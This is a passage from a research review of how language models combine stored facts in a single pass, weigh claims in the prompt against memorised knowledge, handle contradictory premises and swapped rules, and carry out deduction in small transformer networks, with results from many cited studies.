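This counts against the view that a model trained on text can represent only how often things go together. The contrast between the older models and GPT-4 may be partly an artefact, because the researchers tested them differently and GPT-4 had also been trained further to answer questions. A property that holds in principle also does not follow by logic, since an airplane that has lost its wings is still an airplane. GPT-4 may have learned the distinction from the many texts in which people explain why things have the parts they do. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan did not test whether a model uses the distinction when it draws conclusions.

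### Two-hop questions

Other experiments require a model to combine two facts. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", it must recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. The question does not mention Lennon, the "bridge entity" that links the two facts. When a model must answer immediately, without first writing "John Lennon", a correct answer may show that it combined the facts inside the network, which is called latent reasoning.

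A model may also answer correctly without combining facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it saw that name in the same texts as "Scarlett Johansson", or because it is a common answer. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

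Invented facts allow a more controlled test. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on every fact separately. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach them to combine the two facts. They then asked the combined question about the other 243 pairs.

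The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues could measure the probability of each answer in only two of the models, and in both, the correct city was no more probable than a city taken at random from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to repair the failure. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so if a later layer stores the marriage and an earlier one stores the birthplace, the network retrieves the spouse too late to look up the city. If facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone could not explain a score at chance. They still tried forcing the marriage into earlier layers and the birthplace into later ones, but this did not help.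 Training a middle layer to represent the spouse did not help either, because the training did not carry over to new couples.

Three changes did raise accuracy above chance: putting both facts in the same training document, putting both in the prompt, and pairing a newly taught fact with one the model knew from pretraining. The same-document result is ambiguous, because a model that reads "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" together can learn to link Russ directly to Showing. The third change gives the best evidence of latent reasoning. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about invented people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created that language. The model could not have seen Nadia and Scala's creator together. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of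 the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions. So it could combine facts from separate texts, but often failed even when it knew both.

### Which facts can take part

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for kinds of pretraining text that would teach models to combine facts. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, the corpus also contained text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Everyone else appeared only in biographies that stated single facts. The table shows how often the smallest model answered two-hop questions:

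| Extra text about the exposed people | Exposed people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54% | 1% |
| Structured records that leave the friend unnamed | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records of both kinds | 76% | 1% |

Accuracy for people who had never appeared in a combined text stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine formats that Karmim and colleagues tried. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because a Llama-style model trained on one format answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people correctly but only 1% of two-hop questions. The models failed three-hop questions about everyone, including people who had appeared in combined texts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people, not a reusable way of combining facts. Some of the correct answers about people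 who had appeared in combined texts could be recall, because a sentence about the birthday of someone's unnamed friend already states a combined fact.

They describe exposure to combined text as a necessary condition, which seems too strong given the results for Nadia, who had appeared only in single facts. In their design, the people who lacked exposure were linked only to one another, so neither of the facts in a question about them had ever been part of a combination. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, vary the two facts independently. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about meaningless symbols and on some two-hop questions, then tested it on new questions:

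| Had the first fact appeared in a two-hop training question? | Had the second? | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The second fact is the one that matters. This fits the result for Nadia, because pretraining text probably used facts about Scala in many combinations. It also fits Karmim and colleagues' result, because for their unexposed people, no second fact had ever been part of a combination.

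Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers turn it into an output token. For a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers must then look up the second fact, which they have learned to do only for facts that appeared as the second half of a two-hop training question. The other facts are stored only in the lower layers, so the network can look them up from a name in the question but not from a bridge entity it has just found.

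Training the upper layers to look up single facts from internal representations improved the results substantially. The results also improved substantially with a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice and so passes the bridge entity through the lower layers again. Writing the bridge entity down has a similar effect, because the name re-enters the network as an ordinary input token.

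But looping is not always enough. The looped models that Zhang and colleagues tested did well on all four kinds of question. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, however, Zhang and Chen (2026) report that a looped transformer answered almost none of their two-hop questions when the bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. They designed three networks that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an input token. Two of the three answered almost perfectly when the training loss counted only the answers. When it counted every token, as in ordinary pretraining, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts. If this holds for larger models, continued next-token training can make a model worse at combining facts that it still remembers.

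### Larger models and well-known facts

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and recent large ones do much better on facts from pretraining. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that chain unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

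| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the two newer models, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

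Models are worse at using one recalled fact to look up another than at recalling several facts separately. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still be unable to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got this sum right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%, but when asked to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it scored only 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89% to 36%.

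OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts. To answer one of them, a model had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then replaced "Belgrade" with descriptions that took more steps to resolve:

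| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital furthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, and Subramani chose these examples because they were instructive. Still, it seems unlikely that a model could reach 70% on the second question by association alone, since the prompt was new. Subramani estimates that Astra can make four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and suspects that a looped design is the reason. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* treats accounts of Astra's architecture as rumour.

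These results show that models can sometimes combine stored facts in a single pass. But the facts tested are well known, and nobody outside the laboratories that train the models can tell how often the training data used them in combination. The results do not show that a newly learned fact will combine with everything else a model knows. Accuracy also falls as the chain gets longer, even when the model can complete the shorter chain every time. If a model's beliefs were deductively closed, a conclusion five steps away would be as available as one a single step away.

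### When the facts are in the prompt

A model that fails to combine stored facts might be unable to make the inference, or unable to recall the facts when they are needed. Putting the facts in the prompt helps to distinguish between these explanations, because the model then only has to connect them.

Some models fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens each, and tested them without any fine-tuning. The prompt gave three people's birth years in sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more sentences each matched a new person to one of these, for example by stating that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". When the prompt stated the year directly, every type of model scored at least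 99%. When the model had to combine two statements, almost all of them scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text came between the statements.

The smaller models therefore could not connect the facts, at least without writing anything down, but more capable models can. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables listing every possible answer at each hop, so it needed no stored knowledge. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions without written steps. On a separate look-up test with chains of up to ten hops, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports 63% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Following links between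 arbitrary entries in a table is close to applying a rule regardless of subject matter.

When a model fails to combine facts it learned separately, this shows only that training did not teach it everything those facts imply. It might still deduce the same conclusion if the premises were in its context. A model may also learn two claims that cannot both be true and never connect them. Krestnikov's small models, for instance, learned false rules for addition and subtraction that contradicted each other, with no apparent effect. In a stronger model, the conflict might appear only when a question or the model's own writing brings up both claims.

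Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether writing lets models combine facts they learned separately. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about invented categories. The documents contained facts with the same structure as "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and the test questions asked for conclusions like "dogs are warm-blooded". One group of models also trained on implications that another model had written after reading all the documents. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train other models to reason in writing about what they remembered before answering.

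On questions that required two facts, the model did about as well with written thinking as it did with all the documents in the prompt. Written thinking also worked on a second set of categories that the reinforcement learning had not covered, so the habit of recalling facts and reasoning from them in writing carried over. Training on written-out implications gave no measurable benefit on that second set. The model learned the conclusions it had read but did not start drawing new ones from other facts.

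Reversals improved when the model could reach the answer by another route through the facts it had learned. On strict reversals, where it could only turn the original statement around, it did better than without thinking but remained well below a model with the facts in its prompt. In one successful attempt, the model was asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken. It listed names it remembered and recalled each person's description until one matched. This method is sound, but it never requires the model to go from the description to the name, the step that ordinary fine-tuning had failed to teach. It also depends on the model listing the right name and recalling that person's description correctly. Chaudhry and colleagues had made it easier for the model to list the right name by training it to produce names from the dataset at random.

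## Conflicting statements in the prompt

In Chaudhry and colleagues' study, models could combine separately learned facts once the models had written them down. Writing two claims side by side also exposes any conflict between them, and the model then has to choose which one to use. Researchers can study that choice by putting conflicting claims in the prompt and changing one feature at a time, such as how often a claim appears.

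### One false statement against a memory

The simplest test is a prompt such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can answer from the prompt or from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights alone. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) wrote 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries and tested 31 openly available models.

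Repeating the false statement had a very large effect. When it appeared once, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights chose the prompt's city 29% of the time. When it appeared twice, every Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, chose that city 85% to 97% of the time, even though the second copy added no evidence. The researchers ran this test only on Pythia.

Irrelevant text could do as much as repetition. The researchers added 128 tokens about plant cells to the prompt for the same 2.8-billion-weight model:

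| Order of the prompt | Chose the prompt's city |
|---|---|
| False statement, question | 29% |
| False statement, plant biology, question | 93% |
| Plant biology, false statement, question | 41% |

A preference for recent information cannot explain this, because the false statement had the most influence when it was furthest from the question. The effect is also not general, since the same passage made the prompt's city up to 39 percentage points less likely in some Qwen3 and Ministral models.

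The wording of the question mattered even more. After "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital. When it had to continue "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it favoured the memorised capital 95% of the time. Both prompts contain the same claim and ask for the same fact, so a reasoner that had settled on which source to believe would answer them the same way. A good predictor of text, however, should give the wording some weight, because "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge.

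Prior confidence has a less regular effect. In 17 of the 31 models, answers came from memory clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text, and whose capitals the models had presumably seen more often. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern. It may have trained on so much text that it knows even obscure capitals well, or the frequency of a name in ordinary text may not reflect its frequency in the training data. Larger models also tended to rely more on memory, partly because some smaller models did not know the answers. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not say who wrote the test books even without a conflict.

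Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London". This barely affected the smallest Pythia model, which seems to have responded to the city's name regardless of the negation. In the 12-billion-weight model, the negation lowered the choice of the named city by 42 points.

### How training sets the balance

A model learns during training when it is useful to draw on information in the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, then tested the models with prompts that contradicted the biographies.

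When each training document described a person only once, the models memorised the details but did not learn to read such details from a prompt. When a document contained two paraphrased biographies of the same person, the models learned both skills, because they could predict the second biography by looking back at the first. But the first biography was never wrong in this training data, and when a prompt contradicted what the models had memorised, they followed the prompt almost regardless of how well they had memorised the facts.

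Kim and colleagues next replaced 1% of the details in the first biography with random ones, so that some documents contradicted themselves. The models still followed the prompt early in training, but moved towards memory as their recall improved. A simple calculation shows why they might. Copying from the first biography now gives the right detail 99% of the time. If memory is right with probability a, and the two sources err independently, the odds in favour of memory when they disagree are

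0.01a ÷ 0.99(1 − a)

This is above 1 only if a is above 0.99, so a predictor should switch once its memory is more reliable than the page.

By the end of training, the models had also lost much of their ability to read from the prompt. They answered only 31.5% of questions correctly when the prompt described a person who was not in the corpus, although any sensible weighing would have favored the prompt when there was nothing to remember. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ability decayed because the models seldom needed it. Making some people far more common than others in the corpus raised the figure to 84.0%, since the models still needed the prompt for the rare people. These models relied on memory for the most frequent people and on the prompt for the rarest. Uneven frequency did not produce this pattern without the 1% of errors.

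Similarly, copies of Pythia saved early in pretraining relied on the prompt, and copies saved later relied on memory. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can reverse this. The 6.9-billion-weight Pythia gave its memorised answer in 87% of conflicts and the prompt's answer in 5% at the end of pretraining, compared with 18% and 78% after instruction tuning. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Ministral models relied on memory for capitals 41 points more than the base models did, although the plain-text prompts may not have suited models tuned for chat.

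A model's architecture also affects how often it repeats falsehoods from the prompt. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Pythia with Mamba, a family of models trained on the same corpus. Instead of using attention, Mamba keeps a running summary that it updates as it reads. The researchers planted falsehoods, such as that Australia's capital is Sydney, among true statements. At 2.8 billion weights, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 trials and Mamba in 566. At 1.4 billion weights, with texts of 31 lines, Pythia repeated it in 96% of trials and Mamba in 29%. The difference remained among facts that both models knew.

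Two worked examples in each prompt instructed the models to answer only from the text, so these rates are not evidence of gullibility. The examples may also be one reason why the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia followed the text nearly every time here but only 29% of the time in Fouilhé and colleagues' shortest prompts.

### When several documents disagree

Chatbots that search the web often put several retrieved passages in the prompt. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) uses 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web passages for each. When given all the passages, four models gave the answer that most passages supported on 68% to 73% of questions.

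In another test, the prompt contained only passages that opposed the model's initial answer. Different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have heard before.

Under Bayes' theorem, several paraphrases of one document should count as one source. By this measure, the models gave them at least as much weight as separate documents, which is hard to justify as a way of weighing evidence. A second measure suggests that paraphrases had less influence. When an answer changed, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, but 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. These averages exclude answers that never changed, so the figure for paraphrases may be higher because they also changed some answers that were harder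 to change. The models that labelled the passages in the collection rated three quarters of them as weak, so an extra document may not have added much evidence either.

The order of passages also matters. Naphade reports that earlier passages had more influence, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect of this kind in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. They had Llama-3.1-8B summarize passages about different things that share a name, and estimated each passage's influence by how much it raised the probability another model assigned to the summary. The first passage had 69% of the total influence, although there were about three passages on average and a balanced summary would have used them equally.

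Yang and colleagues also tested seven models on questions with a single right answer. GPT-5 answered 68.0% correctly when the passages came from different dates, 61.5% when one contained misinformation, and 43.6% when they contained conflicting chains of inference. No model reached 50% on the last kind. These questions require a model to find the faulty step, which it cannot do by counting passages or relying on the first one.

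Naphade left out the names of the sources, so the experiment does not test whether a source's authority affects the model's answer. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) cites earlier work in which both the authority of sources and the number that agreed influenced models' choices. A model's own account of what persuaded it is unreliable. On Naphade's questions, Llama-3.1-70B correctly named the passage whose removal would most change its answer only 26% of the time.

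### Conclusions that outlast their premises

People can debate which of two conflicting web pages to believe, but in a logic problem the rules determine what still follows after a premise changes. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) tested three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, on problems generated from one template of facts, if-then rules and yes-or-no questions. The models solved all the original problems, but their accuracy fell to zero when the researchers added a fact that contradicted the others. The researchers call this logic inertia, meaning that a model continues a learned line of deduction after its premises have become inconsistent.

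The score of zero overstates the failure. Once the premises conflict, the scoring treats "False" as the right answer to every question, and a single "True" fails the whole problem. Treating "False" as always right is only one option, since someone revising their beliefs might reject the added fact and keep the original answers. Islam and colleagues' test with broken chains had a similar weakness.

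Deleting a rule gives better evidence because the correct answer doesn't depend on a special convention. When the researchers removed a rule that the original conclusions needed, those conclusions no longer followed. The three models solved only 25% to 30% of these problems. A model that had learned which answers usually go with the template, without checking the premises, would make this kind of mistake.

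GPT-4o, a larger model, gave the expected answer to 56.0% of the questions with contradictory premises. Given "if A then B", "A" and "not B", it often pointed out the conflict and then concluded B anyway. B follows from the first two premises by modus ponens, so the model applied a rule of inference correctly, but it did not revise its premises after pointing out that they conflicted.

Bao and colleagues also tried to train this away. They first trained models to check the premises before deducing anything. The trained models could solve every problem in its original wording, but accuracy fell to 33% when the researchers reworded the rules with De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (P and Q)" into the equivalent "not P or not Q". The researchers then penalised the models for giving different outputs for equivalent wordings. This fixed the drop in accuracy but made the models less responsive to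 changes that should alter the answer. Finally, the researchers rewarded answers that matched those of a program that applies the rules. Two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights, then solved all the main tests. So models this small can learn to stop at a contradiction, at least in problems built from one template.

### Rules that contradict a habit

A stated rule can also conflict with something the model has seen millions of times. In Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, the prompt contains a short computer program and the formal rules of its language, and the model has to predict the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + means subtraction and < means "greater than". In another, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual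 symbols, and only the rules in the prompt say what they mean. The table shows accuracy on 162 short programs with one of the two notations for the rules:

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, writing out steps | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
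| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The important comparison is between the last two columns. New symbols have no earlier meaning to override, and most of these models did well with them, so they could apply rules they had just read. The rules were no harder with swapped symbols, but several models almost always failed. They are unlikely to have failed because they misunderstood the notation, since most models could match the rules, including the swapped ones, to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly.

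Writing out steps raised Llama-3.3's accuracy with the usual meanings from 25% to 77%, but its accuracy with swapped meanings fell from 5% to 2%. The model apparently kept applying the usual meanings throughout the longer reasoning. Accuracy also depended on how the rules were written. With swapped meanings, QwQ scored 7% when the rules described each tiny step of a calculation and 71% when they described larger steps, although both sets of rules define the same language.

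Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a language model can follow a stated rule over a strong habit, but the habit returned on harder problems. On long machine-generated programs, typically about 800 lines, the model's accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings and 39% with swapped ones. The two figures should have been closer if length had only made it lose track of the calculation. *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning …”*, from the researchers' institute, CosmicAI, reports that Gemini was the only one of the 11 models to perform consistently well across the study's three tasks. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

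In a follow-up by the same group, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked openly available models whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, swapped meanings lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points and new symbols by 32. The new symbols did more harm this time, which seems at first to contradict the main finding.

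The task probably explains the difference. The programs contained five kinds of error, such as using an undeclared variable or leaving a loop that had never started. Only division by zero involves a symbol whose meaning the rules swap, so the models can still identify the other four by reading the symbols as usual. Division by zero accounts for one program in six, and missing all of those would lower the score by about 17 points, close to the observed drop. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero did fall when the meanings changed. The new symbols, by contrast, also replaced words such as "break" and "continue", which the models needed to recognise other errors.

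### Two rules with the same answers

When a prompt swaps the meanings of symbols, a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the stated rule, because habit would usually have led to a different answer. If the symbols keep their usual meanings, a correct answer could come from either the rule or habit. Liao and Liang built an experiment in which two rules give the same answer on every training example, to see which one a model learns.

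The training documents consist of short statements in an artificial language. Translated into English, a document might contain three statements that a door is red and a later one that it is blue, with statements about other objects in between. A question about the door's colour follows, and the right answer is the latest colour given, blue. The colours change from one document to the next, so the model cannot memorise answers.

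The old value always appears several times and the new value exactly once, so "choose the most recent value" and "choose the rarest value" give the same answer in every document. Neither the loss nor any test on documents of this kind can show which rule a model follows.

Liao and Liang trained transformers with 26 million weights. They varied how many times the old value appears, with five settings from 3 to 16, and how far the update is from the question, also with five settings. For each of the 25 combinations, they trained three models with different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training. All 75 models reached an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

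Liao and Liang edited the test documents to separate the rules. They kept the first "red" and changed every other "red" to "blue", so red, red, red, blue became red, blue, blue, blue. The most recent value is still blue, but the rarest is now red. They then measured how the edit changed the log-probability of red minus that of blue. A rise means that the model favours rare values, and a fall means that it favours repeated ones. If the model used only recency, the difference should not consistently rise or fall.

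The results depended heavily on the seed. In the most extreme combination, the measure rose in 9.8% of test documents with one seed, 47.7% with another and 97.7% with the third. Sampling error in each figure is only about 2.5 points. Someone who had trained only the first model would have confidently drawn the opposite conclusion about repetition from someone who had trained only the last. In 13 of the 25 combinations, the seeds differed by more than 30 points. Liao and Liang therefore do not assign a rule to each combination. The measure also tracks shifts in probability, which may be too small to change the model's answer.

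The reading could even change within one training run. One model had answered everything correctly since step 5,000, yet the measure rose in 34% of documents at step 10,000 and in 86% at step 12,000, with nothing unusual in the training loss at either step.

The corpus did affect how the models treated repetition. The measure rose in an average of 48% of documents when the old value appeared three times in training, and 96% when it appeared twelve times, so these models had mostly learned to discount repetition. Pythia, trained on ordinary text, did the opposite and switched to a false capital after one extra copy. The effect of repetition therefore seems to depend on what repetition indicated in the training data, not on transformers as such.

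The corpus also affected when the models learned to find the answer. Some first spent thousands of steps using a shortcut, which was to copy the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. The answer could be at any of three distances, so this was right about a third of the time. The models then switched abruptly to looking up the object in the question. The switch came after 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average when the old value appeared three times, and after about 400 when it appeared twelve times. When Liao and Liang applied their edit before the switch, many models seemed to have a strong bias toward repeated values, although they had not yet learned to look anything up.

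These models are tiny, but the argument does not depend on size. In ordinary text, recency and rarity sometimes disagree, so training can favor one over the other. But the loss does not distinguish between two rules that agree on all the training data. If the rules agree on all the test questions, a perfect score does not show which one the model uses, and adding more questions of the same kind would not help. For example, a model could get every question right on a logic benchmark without deducing anything if the valid conclusion is always also the familiar one.

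## What studies of the network's internals find

Looking inside the network might show which rule a model uses when test scores cannot, as with Liao and Liang's models. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record every number it computes while producing an answer, and change any of them.

### Reading a signal and changing it

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list, so after layer ℓ it is

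x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several units called heads, each of which can draw on different earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the list at each position without using the lists at other positions. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

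The simplest way to study these numbers is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) compare probes to thermometers placed in the hidden layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. For instance, Clemente and colleagues detected a signal of contradiction in GPT-2, but that signal played no part in the model's training.

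To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers have to change that component and see how the network's output changes. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zero or an average. In patching, they replace it with the output the same component gave on a different prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ablation of induction heads. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads raise the probability of B the next time A appears. Without them, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted the study's artificial sequences no better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. This comparison matters because removing almost any part of a network might do some damage.

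### Following a deduction through a small network

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a network small enough to follow in full, with two layers, one attention head in each, and no MLPs. Each problem gives five rules and asks whether another follows from them. In one example the rules are C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F and D>E, where ">" means "implies", and the query is A>F. The model has to write out the chain A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F, and then 1 for "follows" or 0 for "does not follow". It does so in four stages:

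1. **Starting.** Attention copies A, the left side of the query, to the position where the output begins. The model writes "A" and then ">".
2. **Completing a rule.** The first layer copies the left-hand letter of each given rule onto the position of its right-hand letter, so the B in "A>B" now carries an A as well. It also copies the A that the model has just written onto the ">" after it. In the second layer, attention from this ">" goes to the position in the rules that carries an A and brings back the B stored there. The model writes "B".
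3. **Linking to the next rule.** After the model writes a comma, the first layer copies the B onto it. Attention in the second layer then finds the rule that has B on its left, and the model writes "B" to start the next rule. The second and third stages repeat until the chain reaches E>F.
4. **Deciding.** Attention compares F, the right side of the query, with the right-hand letters of the chain. It finds a match, and the model writes "1".

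The second and third stages work in the same way for any of the 20 letters in the training data. The model learned this from 3,072 examples, out of about 469 billion possible problems, and was almost perfectly accurate on new ones. Maltoni and Ferrara observed the network without intervening, but observation is better evidence than usual in a network this simple, because attention is the only way for information to move between positions. In the second and third stages, more than 99% of the attention went to the expected position on average.

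By contrast, a larger network trained to answer 0 or 1 immediately, without the written chain, memorised its 150,000 training examples and did little better than guessing on new ones. In an earlier version of the data, problems with the answer 0 always contained one extra letter, and a small network learned to answer without writing the chain by counting the letters.

A network can also work backwards through several rules before it writes anything. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer trained on branching trees with 16 numbered points. The prompt lists a tree's links in random order, and the model has to write the path from the root to a given end point. If the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9 and point 4 also branches to 13, the model must already have computed which branch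 leads to 9 when it chooses between 8 and 13.

The network does this by starting from 9. The first layer stores each link's upper point with its lower one, and puts 9 at the position where the next token will go. The second layer finds the link from 5 to 9 and adds 5 to the path, the third adds 2, the fourth adds 8, and the fifth reaches 4. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this deduction heads.

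They tested the explanation by swapping the outputs of heads between trees. If the head in the third layer carries only information about which point is two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same point there. After swaps between such trees, the model kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five links. This is strong evidence, because the swaps would have disrupted the model if the heads had carried anything else it needed. Maltoni and Ferrara later repeated the experiment after removing a bias from the way the trees were generated, and confirmed the mechanism.

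Six layers are not enough to climb a longer path one link at a time. For such paths, the same network also works out pieces of the path at other positions, such as those of commas, and joins them together. When this fails too, it uses a heuristic. In the last two layers, nearly every link lowers the score of its lower point and raises the score of its upper point. These effects roughly cancel for points in the middle of the tree, while points with no further branches end up with lower scores. Links that leave the current point are exceptions and don't lower the scores of the points they lead to. The points with the highest scores are therefore those directly below the current point that have further branches. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, but it does not depend on where the goal is.

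### Rule-like parts of large models

Larger models trained on ordinary text also contain components that respond to structure and largely ignore content. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from random tokens and asked it to complete a third. The pattern was either ABA, where the last item repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. The model was right 95% of the time.

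The key experiment used pairs of prompts that had the same answer under different rules. One prompt might follow ABA and end with "tree fish", and the other might follow ABB and end with "fish tree", so the answer to both is "tree". Yang and colleagues copied the output of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. A head that carries the word "tree" should leave the answer unchanged, but a head that carries something like "repeat the second item" should move the answer towards "fish". They found heads of the second kind in the early and middle layers. Heads in later layers then used the predicted role to retrieve the word.

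Inferring a pattern from two examples is not deduction, because a third example could break it. But applying the pattern to arbitrary tokens requires a procedure that works regardless of what the tokens are, and deduction requires this too.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied logic more directly. Their prompts state some facts and a formula, such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B)", where ¬ means "not", and the model must immediately give the value of C. The prompts cover 11 rules of propositional logic, including De Morgan's laws. In two Qwen3 models, a Llama model and a Mistral model, they found four recurring patterns:

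- Early layers mostly process the facts, middle layers the formula, and late layers the question. This order stays the same if the formula comes before the facts.
- Information gathers at the tokens that end each part of the prompt, such as the last token of the formula.
- The model continues to draw on the truth values of the facts in later layers, especially in harder problems.
- Some heads mark the boundaries between parts, some move information to the end of a part, and some retrieve truth values.

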